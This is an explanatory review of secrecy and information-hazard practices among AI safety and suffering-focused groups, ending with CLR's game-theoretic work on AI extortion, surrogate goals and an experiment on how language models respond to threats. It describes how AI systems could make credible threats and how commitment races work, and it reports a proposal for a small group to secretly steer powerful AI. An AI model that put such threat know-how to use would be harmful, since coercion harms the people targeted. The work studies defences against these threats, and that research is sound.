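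Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had handled Roko's post badly whether or not its argument could be repaired. If it could, he thought a loud public scolding was the wrong response, and if it couldn't, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. One commenter agreed that hardly anyone accepted Roko's exact argument, but thought Bensinger had left out that many users had found a similar one plausible.

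Some errors outlasted the ban. Roko had written about one person with nightmares. A newspaper later repeated a rumour that one reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and Wikipedia then attributed to Yudkowsky a statement that "some readers" had suffered nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator found that none of the three sources cited for this claim supported it. The ban had silenced the people best able to correct such rumours early on, though rumours also grow around subjects that people can discuss freely.

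The episode is weak evidence that suppression always backfires, because successful suppression goes unnoticed. Another commenter cited a Reddit technology forum where a program deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, by contrast, deleted a post that people had already read, after publicly shouting at its author. A research group that quietly withholds a paper runs much less risk of attracting such attention.

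### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected release to have a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, who led the institute, explained the decision in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

MIRI's researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Soares could not tell whether their discoveries would also help people build more powerful AI. One possibility was that they would resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that the user always knows how large the error might be. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more reliable but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

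The other possibility was that they resembled probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats on its own but was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Publishing such an insight could speed up AI development before anyone knew how to control the result. Soares favoured caution and possibly very long delays before publishing, because it may take years to learn where an idea leads.

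Soares acknowledged that this danger is smaller if very powerful AI is close, because new theory would have little time to influence its design. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI arrived soon.

His other reasons had less to do with danger. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead tended to avoid having it. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety later, before releasing it more widely. It also saved them time explaining unfinished work to outsiders, who he thought would gain little from it. He compared this work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them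 into a few equations.

MIRI might therefore have left much of its research unpublished, at least for a while, even if nobody had feared speeding up AI. The claim that secrecy helped people think also depends on the researchers' own reports, and Soares wrote that he was describing his beliefs and did not expect to persuade everyone.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and show donors that its work deserved support. Outside researchers would lose insights they could have built on, although this worried him less. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. It had already been checking some work for danger before releasing it. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, said it did so "paranoidly" with a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and did something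 similar with timeless decision theory, which Roko later used.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research behind the policy had largely fallen short of MIRI's hopes. In 2024, it made public communication and policy work its main priorities.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture published its policy in July 2022, partly so that other organisations could copy or improve it. The policy covers who may know what in much more detail than MIRI's announcement does, and it sorts every project into one of three levels.

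| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before the project moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another laboratory | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Not applicable |

Conjecture made its chief executive, Connor Leahy, the "coordinator", who has access to every secret and private project and chooses each new project's level with its leader. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator must justify refusing. Conjecture was still recruiting the outsiders who would approve publication, and its named candidates included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

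These rules make it easier to restrict access to a project than to widen it. A reader of the policy pointed out that because every member must agree before a secret becomes private, a secret becomes harder to reclassify as more people learn it. Yet by Conjecture's own calculation, the secrets known to the most people are the most likely to leak.

Conjecture's policy covers only information that could directly speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Examples include code and techniques that train AI systems faster. The policy also covers the company's interest in a technique someone else has published, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique. It expressly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

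If someone asks about a secret, Conjecture's staff should say that a policy prevents them from answering and explain why it exists. Anyone who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job, including senior managers, but the company promised leniency for honest mistakes. The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, though this does not prove that staff still follow it.

### When understanding AI risk is the hazard

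Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, wanted secrecy for a reason closer to suffering-focused groups' concerns. In *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022), he argues that astronomical suffering could follow if powerful people understood AI risk too well.

A reliable method for giving an AI system a goal would work for almost any goal, good or bad. Ruthenis reasons that describing a perfect world to an AI would take many thousands of bits of information, and that describing a hell would take about as many. People whose methods are too crude to specify a paradise could not specify a hell either, and their AI would probably kill everyone. Once the methods are good enough to specify a paradise, the outcome depends on who chooses the goal.

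Ruthenis trusts hardly anyone with that choice. He expects governments to impose their own ideology, and he thinks even kind people have rarely considered what the whole future should be like. He therefore wants to warn politicians and the public that more capable AI is dangerous without explaining that whoever controlled it could impose their values on the future. He makes an exception for the leaders of major AI laboratories and some prominent researchers. A small group of altruists, probably from his own community, would make the final choice.

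Ruthenis admits that this makes him feel like a supervillain, and he was not sure he should have written the post. One commenter objected that a moment of total control is the disaster to avoid. Another argued that people sincerely believe they would not abuse power until they have it. Ruthenis replied that the struggle to gain and keep power is what corrupts people, and that his group would use its power only once. He offers no evidence that the group would choose well, and if it worked in secret, outsiders could not check.

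Another commenter questioned whether the method would work for any goal at all, since AI systems trained on human writing might absorb some human values. The argument about bits also leaves out threats. It covers people who build a hell on purpose or by accident, but an AI system that knows what humans value could threaten them even if nobody gave it a cruel goal.

A year later, Ruthenis's *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* argued that researchers should not spread information a colleague considers dangerous. Its main example was insights that make AI more capable. The rule exempts ideas that a researcher already knew or later discovers alone. Without this exception, a stranger could stop someone from ever mentioning birds again by declaring the topic dangerous. A commenter suggested adding a time limit, so that a researcher who would have found the idea alone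 within a week would have to stay silent for only a week.

The exception partly answers the worry that the most cautious person would decide for everyone. But it relies on researchers to judge honestly whether they would have had the idea on their own. Ruthenis acknowledges that knowing a secret can influence someone's work without their noticing, so that they later "discover" what a colleague had told them.

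### Capability hazards and threat hazards

MIRI and Conjecture mainly feared that their work would help someone build powerful AI too soon. Even a well-meaning developer can do this after learning a faster training method. Research on threats does harm differently, by giving someone a new reason to coerce others or by making a target more likely to comply. Unlike a faster training method, which works whatever anyone else believes, a threat benefits whoever makes it only if the target gives in.

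Delay is also useful for different reasons in the two cases. If a company keeps a training method secret for three years, safety researchers may gain three years to prepare, even if someone else then discovers it. Staying silent about extortion for three years helps only if threateners would not have thought of the threats themselves, or if developers use the time to build defences. Complete secrecy would also rule out any defence that works only if threateners know about it. MIRI also expected its findings to reach AI developers eventually, but those findings could still be useful if only a few trusted developers had them.

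Researchers withhold code, training techniques and theories of how AI systems pursue goals out of concern about advancing AI capabilities. They may also withhold safety research for this reason because, as MIRI noted, many ideas for controlling AI are close to ideas for improving it. Concern about threats leads them to withhold comparisons of possible threats, analyses of which targets would give in, and detailed accounts of how blackmail might succeed. A comparison of the two fields' publications therefore misses work from both.

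Some work raises both worries. A method that makes an AI system a better negotiator could help it settle disputes peacefully, but could also make it more useful to a company in a hurry and better at extortion. Conjecture's policy would cover such a method because it adds to the system's abilities, and a suffering-focused group might withhold it because it could help with extortion.

The post *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses another mixed case. A "threat model" here is an account of how an AI system could do harm, whether through extortion or otherwise. The post considers whether people who think of a new kind of harm should tell only those who can act on it, because AI developers will probably train future systems on whatever appears online. It also recognises that independent researchers would then see fewer of the latest threat models, making it harder for them to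 do useful work on the dangers that leading groups take most seriously. Fully private discussion would also lose the help of forums and social media, which are at least somewhat effective at pooling information.

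## What do the written guidelines of suffering-focused groups ask authors to hold back?

The fullest written rules from a suffering-focused group are *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which later became CLR, wrote them for people who discuss the far future in public. The guidelines are meant to keep readers from concluding that they should cause human extinction or commit violence. They contain no rule on extortion or acausal blackmail.

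### Pessimism and violence

Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges, who ran EAF, wrote the guidelines with Lukas Gloor and David Althaus, who had written the 2016 essay on s-risks. They worried about readers who hold three beliefs at once. The first is that, on its present course, the future will probably contain more bad than good. The second, which they called "naive consequentialist unilateralism", is that people should always do whatever they themselves expect to have the best results, even against common-sense morality and nearly everyone else's values. The third is that people should take their ideas literally and pursue them in creative, unconventional ways.

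Suppose 10,000 people read an essay and 1,000 of them come to believe that the future will be bad. If 2% of those 1,000 are unilateralists, and half of the unilateralists take their ideas literally, ten readers have all three traits. Halving either the number of pessimists or the share of unilateralists would reduce the ten to five, so EAF needed a reason to concentrate on pessimism. Vollmer and colleagues explain that EAF already discouraged unilateralism, though some readers would adopt it anyway, and that taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism. EAF therefore focused on pessimism, which its own writing might be spreading.

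The guidelines argue that violence would be a mistake even for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. An attempt to wipe out humanity would very likely fail or backfire, and could well leave more suffering than before. Suffering-focused researchers would also lose their reputation, their donors and their access to people working on AI. EAF knew of no specific case of such aggression, so the guidelines were a precaution.

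They also set out a policy on violence. EAF would not accept anyone who committed or advocated severe violence that almost everybody would consider wrong. It asked people to tell Vollmer about anyone advocating or seriously considering such violence, although considering it was not grounds for exclusion. Robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to charity would break the rule. Stealing an unattended laptop for the same purpose would be wrong but not violent, so the rule would not cover it.

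### What EAF asked of authors

EAF made four requests of authors, for blogs, social media, books, talks and scholarly papers. The main one was to reduce the chance that readers would consider causing extinction. EAF wanted authors to think about whether anyone, including people who hear only a garbled version of the text, might conclude that extinction was a good idea or that they should obstruct efforts to prevent it.

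Vollmer and colleagues thought a text especially risky if it praised efforts to increase the risk of extinction, drew attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggested methods. They asked authors to reconsider publishing a text with such ideas at its core. If readers could infer the ideas from a text, they asked authors to look for ways to make that less likely.

In general, EAF recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. It expected this to do about as much good with less risk, since many articles on the theoretical questions already existed. Suppose an author believes that threats between AI systems could make the future worse than an empty universe. An essay defending that view would have to explain how bad the suffering might be and why happiness elsewhere would not make up for it. EAF's advice favours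 writing instead about how to design AI systems that settle disputes without carrying out threats, which the author could do without giving an opinion of the future.

Authors can still share riskier material with researchers, and the guidelines suggest sending it as a Google document or a PDF without uploading it to the public internet. EAF reported that it had raised awareness of s-risks this way. Outsiders who read only published work will miss whatever was shared privately.

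EAF also asked authors who write about fundamental questions to be charitable and balanced. It wanted them to go beyond academic norms by including some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mentioning that many effective altruists accept those arguments. It suggested works to cite, including the philosopher Nick Beckstead's dissertation on the importance of the far future.

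In the same passage, Vollmer and colleagues write that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. The best case for working on s-risks, they write, therefore depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do this work. For example, a negative utilitarian and a classical utilitarian could both expect the 2016 essay's ratio of ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one and still disagree about whether that future was worth having. When these researchers follow the guidelines, they mainly leave out a moral judgement rather than a forecast.

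EAF also asked authors to promote cooperation and compromise, for example through moral trade, in which people with different values each help with something the other cares about. It encouraged them to acknowledge that preventing extinction and ensuring a flourishing future are also ways of improving the long-term future. Finally, it asked them to include graphic descriptions of suffering or vivid descriptions of dystopian futures only where they are necessary for the argument, and to put them in context. Such passages can lead to rash decisions and make unlikely outcomes seem likely.

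A checklist breaks these requests into steps. Before writing, authors should consider whether a more practical topic would bring most of the benefits, and whether existing work already makes the point. Before publishing, they should consider whether their least sophisticated reader might end up more pessimistic than the author. EAF also advised authors to seek comments from people with different views, and offered help from Vollmer and Gloor.

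EAF did not ask anyone to lie or distort their views. If authors could not reconcile cooperation with honesty, it wanted them to choose honesty. But an author can write honestly and still leave out her reasons for caring about the subject, so this clause does not guarantee that readers will know her views.

### No public rule on threat research

The version of 10 September 2019, including its final pages on violence, does not discuss threats made by AI systems. A paper that ranked the threats most likely to work against an AI system could satisfy almost every request. It would address a practical problem, could avoid graphic descriptions, and would give nobody a reason to want extinction. Yet such a paper could help a threatener. An essay arguing that an empty universe would be better than the future we can expect would go against EAF's main request, even if it never mentioned AI.

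If the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had a rule against discussing threats, the rule did not stop it from saying publicly that they matter. In its review of 2019, EAF quoted its research agenda's suggestion that threats by powerful AI systems against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It added non-technical work on such threats to a list of topics it considered very important. EAF also made its communication guidelines public in that review.

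The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not appear to have published a separate rule on threat research either. Its footnote about the harm of drawing attention to s-risks appeared in *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021) and again in its 2022 review, but neither version explains how the harm would come about. CLR could have been thinking of violent pessimists, threateners, or both.

There could be a private rule even without a public one, since EAF's guidelines were themselves private for months. The lack of a public rule also doesn't show what other groups, such as the Center for Reducing Suffering, do.

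### Beckstead's guidelines for the other side

After EAF wrote its guidelines, Beckstead, then a program officer at the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion set for people who worry mainly about extinction. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) is mainly for organisations that write about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.

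Five organisations endorsed his guidelines: Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. So did Bostrom, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman.

Beckstead asked authors not to suggest that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that the future is bound to go well if humanity survives. He asked them to acknowledge that a surviving civilisation might contain great suffering, and he listed conflict involving advanced AI systems among the possible causes. He also asked them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist.

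He put one recommendation in bold because it was especially important to EAF. Where appropriate, authors should mention ways of reducing astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI safety designed with that aim. They should do this only if they were comfortable with it, thought it might help, were addressing an audience likely to be receptive, and followed EAF's guidelines. Extinction-focused authors who wrote about s-risks were therefore supposed to show the same restraint as suffering-focused authors.

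Like EAF, Beckstead put truth above cooperation. He did not want anyone to present an idea as more plausible than they thought it was, cite work that did not deserve it, or support proposals they considered unpromising. His document has the same policy on violence as EAF's but no rule on extortion.

### What EAF expected, and the $1 million grant

Until 2018, researchers focused on s-risks and those focused on extinction had worked together very little, and EAF thought its work had received less attention as a result. On the advice of others in effective altruism, EAF had already decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks. It considered this research more pressing anyway, and it encouraged other suffering-focused people to make the same change.

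EAF expected the guidelines to lead to regular retreats with leading AI safety researchers, advice from senior researchers, and better access to donors and talented recruits. It also hoped that popular introductions to longtermism would give s-risks more space. Some of this was already happening. In May 2019, EAF held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from institutions including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI.

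In July 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Beckstead, one of the grant's two investigators, last updated his guidelines that same month. *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations*, the public page about the award, says EAF needed to communicate carefully partly because its work was speculative and suffering-focused. It also says Open Philanthropy had felt ambivalent about the work so far. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise goals that people with different values share. The page does not mention the guidelines.

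EAF expected its guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant in that context. Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who was by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, reports that a conversation with an EAF manager gave him the impression that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written the guidelines (Knutsson, 2019).

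He then asked both organisations whether the money had depended on the guidelines or on EAF keeping quiet about pessimistic views. Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. In a separate account of his messages to Torges, Knutsson (2019) writes that Torges first said he could not share more information and later said that EAF did not want to engage with him on the issue.

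The guidelines probably helped EAF win the grant, since they served the purpose Open Philanthropy gave for it. No public document shows that the grant was payment for the guidelines or that Open Philanthropy required them. Neither the refusals to answer nor Knutsson's account of a private conversation settles the question.

### Was the exchange fair?

A commenter on EAF's review thought the bargain looked one-sided. Classical utilitarians already have reason to care about futures full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning them, but suffering-focused authors were supposed to cite arguments against their own moral views and soften their criticism of opposing ones. The commenter could see the exchange as good for work on s-risks but bad for anyone who thought it important to promote suffering-focused ethics. One solution might be to have a separate organisation for each purpose.

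EAF replied that both sets of guidelines recommend mentioning moral uncertainty and arguments that matter to the other side. It also thought that nuanced, balanced arguments would persuade more people within effective altruism, though it was less sure about people outside the movement. It said most feedback had been positive and that, in the worst case, it could drop the guidelines. The commenter still saw a difference between the two sides but accepted that the arrangement might be fair anyway.

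Beckstead's text partly supports the objection. He asked extinction-focused authors to disclose their moral assumptions, which goes beyond mentioning practical concerns they already shared. But he did not ask them to include the best arguments against their own views, which EAF did ask of its authors.

The commenter also asked whether EAF would discourage people from arguing, honestly and politely, that other causes deserve priority over preventing extinction. EAF answered that this seemed fine. It was more hesitant about advocacy of voluntary human extinction, which might inspire riskier writing, depending on the framing and context. By this account, the guidelines allowed open disagreement about priorities.

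### Knutsson's criticism

Torges sent Knutsson both sets of guidelines privately in July 2019. Each included a request to get permission before sharing it further, and Beckstead's also included a note that it was not intended for publication. In a message that Knutsson quotes, Torges wrote that the coordinated effort meant "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He expected discussion to improve anyway, because EAF's perspective would be taken into account in more widely read texts. EAF had already commented on material from 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by Ord.

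Knutsson objected that people with money and influence were deciding out of public view which moral ideas others should write about. He understood Torges to mean that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded, although the text only encourages authors to follow them. He was told, in effect, that he could probably get future funding if he followed them. He declined to endorse them, partly because he did not think a university employee should, and asked FRI to remove him from its website. A message from Torges suggests that the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford, had similar reservations.

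Knutsson's most concrete examples concern his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which challenges the moral views of several people who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. After a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. Vollmer also told Knutsson about a conversation with someone who was about to quote the paper in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

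In these examples, EAF tried to influence how people, including some it did not employ, presented an argument about ethics. The examples do not show that it stopped anyone from publishing. The paper kept its title, and the forum post appeared. The examples also do not concern research on threats.

Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Critics of classical utilitarianism have long objected that it could justify killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings, yet its supporters had promoted related views for years without comparable guidelines. He suspected that they also wanted to weaken a rival moral outlook. He has a point about the risk, because a person who expects a wonderful future can also act alone in dangerous ways. But Beckstead addressed this by asking longtermist authors to warn against extremism and to point readers to moral uncertainty and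 the case for good behaviour. Knutsson's suspicion about motives is harder to test, and he writes that he lacks conclusive evidence for some of what he describes.

Most commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum were unpersuaded by Knutsson's essay. In a discussion of it there, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one commenter called guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "very reasonable" and complained that Knutsson had not given the people he accused a chance to reply. Another, who had never met anyone named in the essay, said that publishing confidential correspondence was generally bad practice. But the forum serves the movement Knutsson was criticising, so these reactions are weak evidence of how outsiders would see the arrangement.

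In its list of mistakes for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote that it had not sought feedback on the guidelines systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied. It also thought it should have published their full text sooner.

### Whether the guidelines are still in force

EAF had promised to reassess the costs and benefits of the guidelines at the end of 2020. By then it had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* postponed the evaluation by a few months. In 2021, after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It admitted that it had not given the review as many resources as it wanted, and planned a more thorough one for 2022. After revisiting its communication strategy, it might try podcasts, public talks and forum posts.

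The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* does not mention the guidelines or any result of that review. CLR planned to investigate which kinds of mass outreach within effective altruism would help most, because it expected its community's growth to stagnate at a low rate without such outreach. It is unclear whether CLR renewed the commitment after 2022, replaced it or let it lapse.

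## What have suffering-focused researchers published about threats and extortion?

Suffering-focused researchers have published a good deal about threats, mostly using game theory. Most of the technical work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and much of it concerns one proposal for making threats less dangerous.

### The 2020 research agenda

Clifton's agenda, published in January 2020, is the broadest. Its preface contains the warning about threats against altruistic values that the Effective Altruism Foundation quoted in its review of 2019. The warning covers threats made by AI systems and by people with AI assistance. In the preface, Clifton also ranks s-risks from conflict, as opposed to malevolence or accident, among the most important, tractable and neglected s-risks, and cites the Cold War as a past example of dangerous threats.

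The agenda has six main topics, and threats come up under all of them, though only briefly under two.

| Topic | Main subject | What it covers on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | How power may be distributed when very powerful AI arrives | Possible case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking, extortion rackets and nuclear deterrence |
| Credibility | When one agent has reason to believe what another says it will do | Why a target would believe a threat |
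| Peaceful bargaining | How to settle disputes without destructive conflict | Surrogate goals as a defence |
| Current AI architectures | How today's AI systems learn to cooperate | Briefly, whether standard safety training would find a tendency to make destructive threats |
| Humans in the loop | How people bargain with AI systems or through them | Threats between AI systems that act for different people |
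| Foundations of rational agency | How agents should reason about others who think as they do | Briefly, that some decision theories leave an agent open to blackmail |

A threatener gains nothing by carrying out a threat after the target has refused, so the target has little reason to believe it, a problem Roko's critics also raised. Clifton describes three ways a threat can still be credible. A threatener who deals with many targets can carry out threats to build a reputation. People often punish unfair treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off, and AI systems that people supervise, or that learn among other agents, might do the same. A threatener can also commit in advance by removing the option of backing down.

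AI could make commitments of this kind much easier, since a program might be able to rewrite itself and let others inspect the result. The danger is that each side will race to commit first, like two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. Transparency could help, since a country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device. But it could also encourage commitments, since throwing out the wheel only helps a driver if the other driver can see it happen.

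Clifton distinguishes two kinds of threats that an AI system acting for people might face. The first kind is against the system's own work, such as a threat to destroy its resources, and the second is against whatever its human overseer values most. He thinks the second could be much worse, and wants to know what would lead a threatener to choose the first.

The agenda also has a short passage on the risks of this research. Clifton writes that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more likely. He adds that naive use of idealised models of rationality can do harm, as critics have said of Cold War strategy. He therefore lists the dangers of progress in this area as a separate research topic. The passage sets no rules about what to publish.

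### How surrogate goals work

The agenda's main defence against threats is the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what people value. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that Baumann's 2017 post on surrogate goals was a runner-up for an AI alignment prize, and that Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

Clifton explains the idea by adding a representative, an AI agent that bargains for the Target, to the threat game. The Target gives this agent a goal that the Target itself does not care about. One example from this literature is preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. The representative must take threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats of real harm. It therefore treats the sphere as a loss of 10, the same as the real harm, although the Target would lose nothing if the sphere were made.

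The Threatener can now make either of two threats, and gains 5 from either one if the representative gives in. If the representative refuses, the Threatener loses 2 by carrying out the real threat but 1.9 by making the sphere. The Threatener therefore never does worse by threatening to make the sphere, and does slightly better when the representative refuses.

Suppose the representative gives in 70% of the time. Without the surrogate goal, the Target expects to lose 6.5, with 3.5 from giving in and 3 from threats carried out. With it, the Target expects to lose only the 3.5. The Threatener's expected gain rises slightly, from 2.9 to 2.93. The surrogate goal removes the harm when extortion fails, but the Target still hands over its resources as often as before.

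The proposal works only if it leaves the Threatener no worse off. If the representative gave in less often to threats to make the sphere, the Threatener would go back to threatening real harm. But if threats to make the sphere took far fewer resources or succeeded far more often than real ones, they would attract more extortion. The effect is small in this example, where a real threat is worth making if the representative gives in more than 29% of the time, and a threat to make the sphere is worth making if the representative gives in more than 28% of the time.

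Oesterheld and colleagues compare using a surrogate goal with committing never to give in, which would leave the other side worse off. They also see an advantage over paying potential threateners to go away, because setting the right payment requires judging how strong each side's bargaining position is, and using a surrogate goal does not.

### What could go wrong with surrogate goals

The Threatener has to believe that the surrogate goal is real, but nobody can directly read the goals of an advanced AI system. Clifton suggests a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing others. The representative might use one to show that it has the surrogate goal without revealing whether it would give in.

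Another difficulty is that the Target may not know how a threatener compares the two threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this private information as one of two key obstacles. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through damage to its reputation. If most threateners would lose 2 by doing the real harm but a few would lose only 1, those few will not switch to a surrogate threat with a loss of 1.9. The Target could choose a surrogate threat with a loss of 0.9, but ordinary threateners would then find extortion worthwhile if the representative gave in just 15% of the time. The Target has to accept either more threats or some threats of real harm.

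A representative might also repeat the reasoning that led to its first surrogate goal. Once it cares about the sphere, it could adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the sphere, then a third to protect the second. Each new goal has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the Target could end up giving away much more than with only one.

A careless or incompetent threatener may ignore the surrogate goal. The Target could discourage this by having its representative give in less often to threats of real harm. But if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal anyway, that policy would lead to more of the harm the Target wanted to avoid.

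### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they respond to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also has a threat that nobody should care about, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

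The researchers compared four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in a prompt and told the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further on examples, so that it would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
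- They used the same three steps but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, they sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

They also checked whether each method changed the model's behaviour when nobody was making a threat, since an agent that always tried to stop people burning money would be a nuisance. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but there was no threat, the three-step method changed the model's choices by at most about 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% if the model could reason in writing before answering, and by more than 10% if it couldn't. The three-step method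 also had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability, so the researchers favoured it overall.

The models' starting behaviour depended partly on the instructions. In early trials, some models refused every threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer prompts to correct both problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the model was very outdated by the time the paper appeared two years later.

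The experiment covers only the target's side, and no human or machine had to choose which threat to make, so the results do not show that threats would move to the surrogate goal. The scenarios also make the two threats unusually easy to match. A shop owner facing hostile advertisements could run friendly ones in reply, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Safe Pareto improvements

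Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In the paper, each player sends a representative to play a game for them. Before play starts, the players can jointly change the representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some moves or telling the representatives to value outcomes differently. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is sure to do at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

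The guarantee matters because parties in a dispute often disagree about who would win. In the game of chicken, two players could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will accept if each expects the other to swerve. Each also has a reason to feign confidence. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because the parties can accept it without predicting the outcome.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on the game of chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The first number in each pair is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

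| Choices | Original game | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In every row, both players do at least as well after the agreement. The improvement comes from a third move, Concede, which only Player 2 can make and which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede voluntarily because swerving always gives them a higher payoff, but conceding produces a total of 8, while the other moves produce at most 6.

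Under the agreement, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both are bound by what they wrote. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 gives back 3, which leaves Player 1 with 5 and Player 2 with 3. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and both swerve otherwise, which gives each an average of −2.

The agreement makes a crash less harmful without encouraging daring, because it halves all the differences between each player's payoffs. In the original game, a player who dares rather than swerves gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. Under the agreement, these amounts are 1 and 5. In both versions, daring is the better choice only if the chance that the other player will dare is below one in six.

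The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the players will treat the two games alike. This is reasonable for agents that care only about expected payoffs. But people might dare more often once a crash seems milder, and then the guarantee would fail. For example, two players who would both have swerved and earned 3 each would instead get −2 each if the agreement led them both to dare.

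These improvements can also be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem is NP-complete under some assumptions about how representatives play, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Later papers extend the theory. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies it to players who submit computer programs to act for them. In a procedure called renegotiation, the programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result would be wasteful for both sides, they switch to one that is better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

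Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who can also pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the outcome. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in almost every game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, produced more frequent and larger improvements than earlier methods did. But random games may not resemble the disputes AI systems will have.

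### Research on conflict between AI systems

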